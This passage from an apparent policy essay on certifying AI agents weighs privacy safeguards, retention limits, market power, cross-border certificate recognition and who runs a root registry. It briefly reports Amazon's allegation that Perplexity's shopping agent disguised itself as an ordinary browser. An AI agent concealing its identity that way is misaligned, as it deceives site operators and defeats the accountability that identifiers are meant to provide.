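A smaller *ε* gives more privacy but requires more noise. Suppose 412 customers run more than 1,000 agents each. With *ε* = 0.1, the published total would typically be off by about ten, and including any one customer would change the probability of a given answer by at most 11%. After thirty such questions about the same customers, including one of them could change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of up to about 20. The shop also can't use aggregate totals to find out who ordered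 4,000 hinges and didn't pay, because that question is about one customer.

**Court orders** would require a judge to approve the government's access to the records. How much this helps depends on the court and on what it may order. In April 2013, a secret US court ordered a division of Verizon to give the National Security Agency daily records of all its customers' domestic calls. Congress ended that kind of bulk collection only in 2015, two years after a leak made it public. A requirement to name one agent and one suspected offence in each order would have prevented such collection. Chan and colleagues also suggest more openness about government requests for data, which would at least let the public see how often the police ask.

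This safeguard protects people very little in a country where courts do what the government wants, and the only reliable protection there is not to have the records.

**Limits on retention** come closest to that. The deployer's 2,000 customers generate 30 million task records a year. If the deployer deletes each record after 90 days, a thief or a new government would find only about 7.4 million, none of them older than that. For a purchase of hinges with a 30-day invoice, 90 days is probably long enough. But harms such as bias in hiring may take years to show, so the retention period could vary by activity, with years for hiring and weeks for shopping.

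European courts might strike down a law that required every deployer to keep all its records. In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive under which phone and internet companies had to keep records of all their customers' communications for six months to two years. The court found the interference with privacy disproportionate, partly because the directive covered people with no connection to any crime.

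These safeguards control who uses the records, but most of them leave one organisation with a lot of power over its own database. Chan and colleagues mention data trusts, in which users or their representatives decide who gets access. Designers can go further by never creating the record. With short-lived credentials, for example, the certifier doesn't learn where the woman's agent goes. Her deployer still sees everything unless she runs her own model, which shops may not accept.

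### Market power

Certification costs about the same for a large deployer as for a small one. Suppose a certifier charges €9,000 per test, and a deployer must retest its product each time it changes its model, which it does four times a year. A deployer with 2,000 customers could cover the annual cost of €36,000 by charging each of them €18. A newcomer with 20 customers would have to charge each of them €1,800, so it may never grow large enough to spread the cost, even if its agent is better.

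Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home has no deployer to vouch for her. If shops accept only agents from approved deployers, she has to switch to one of them, and Chan and colleagues point out that its agents may not suit her, for instance because they work badly in a less common language. If most of society relies on a few deployers, a fault at one of them also affects far more people.

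The companies that check agents may also sell competing ones. Several cloud companies sell agents, so a duty to question customers would let them ask rivals among those customers how many agents they run and for whom. Shops can misuse identifiers by refusing agents that help customers compare prices. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent disguised itself as an ordinary browser. Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing who is using its site, but it also has its own shopping assistant, and accurate identifiers would make it easier to block a competitor's.

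Chipmakers have similar power higher up the supply chain. Nvidia has said it will stop selling AI chips to buyers that rent more than half of their graphics processors to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit. The Standard reports that Nvidia will also require some foreign cloud companies to use its location-tracking software. Many governments might approve of both conditions, but the conditions still show how much one supplier can decide through its terms of sale.

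Incumbents could shape the certificates too. If the largest deployers pay for the certifier and write its tests, they can choose tests that their own products pass easily and unusual designs fail. This wouldn't require a conspiracy, because the people who know most about testing agents mostly work for those companies.

Chan and colleagues' main answer is free certification, modelled on Let's Encrypt, with open-source software that lets people add identifiers to agents they run themselves. This would largely solve the problem for the woman at home when a shop only wants to know who is responsible for the agent. Expert testing would still cost money, so the newcomer with 20 customers would still pay €1,800 per customer wherever shops demand evidence of how an agent behaves. Public money could cover part of that cost, or shops could accept a deposit or insurance instead of a test.

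Even with free tools, a marketplace could refuse a home user's certificate simply because it came from a small certifier. Competition authorities could require dominant marketplaces to publish their conditions and accept any certificate that meets them, including those held by rivals' agents. Without such a rule, the largest marketplaces may not accept open-source identifiers, even if they are easy to obtain.

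### Recognising certificates from other countries

The furniture maker's agent may buy from shops in ten countries, and certifying it ten times would be wasteful. Governments could agree to recognise one another's certificates. Thirty countries would need 435 agreements to do this in pairs, so a joint arrangement is far more practical.

The EU has a certification system for electronic signatures. Each member state supervises its own certifiers and publishes a list of those that qualify, and every state recognizes qualified signatures from the others. This works because the states share the same law and a court to interpret it, but a shop outside the EU has neither to rely on.

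The Common Criteria, a scheme for testing the security of computer products, may be a closer model. Around thirty countries take part, but since 2014 they have generally recognised one another's certificates only for less demanding tests. A country can insist on its own laboratories for the more demanding ones. Agent certificates could work the same way. Brazil should be able to accept a Dutch certifier's statement that a company exists and controls an agent, because that is easy to check, but it may want its own tests of how the agent handles Portuguese instructions or Brazilian consumer law.

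Recognition also lets weak supervision spread. If one country licenses certifiers that approve everything, deployers will go there, and every shop in the arrangement will receive those certifiers' certificates. The members need a way to suspend a certifier, or a whole country, without each member discovering the problem separately.

### Who runs the root registry

Software that checks certificates needs a list of certifiers to trust, called the root registry. Whoever keeps that list can in effect decide whose agents may do business.

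A single government would have clear legal authority, but other countries would be unlikely to let it decide which of their companies can trade. Payment companies or marketplaces could run the list more quickly, as browser makers do for websites, but they would have the conflicts of interest already described. An international non-profit could also run it. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation in Switzerland, which regulators from many countries oversee, is already at the top of the chain for vLEI credentials. It has experience identifying companies but none testing AI.

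Any of them could come under pressure in a war. In 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, to cut off Russia's domains. ICANN refused because it saw its role as keeping the system working for everyone. Sanctions stopped some Russian websites from renewing their security certificates, and Russia responded by setting up its own certificate authority, which the main Western browsers don't trust. A root registry for agents could split in the same way, and a shop would then have to decide which of the other side's agents to trust, if any.

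A registry would be a less attractive target if it listed only certifiers and the kinds of claim each may certify, and held no records of agents, users or purchases. Separate registries could cover legal identity, on which countries agree most easily, and tests of behaviour, on which agreement is harder. Shops should remain free to trust a certifier that isn't on the list. The furniture maker could then keep buying hinges from its supplier of twenty years, even if its own country was in a dispute with whoever ran the registry.
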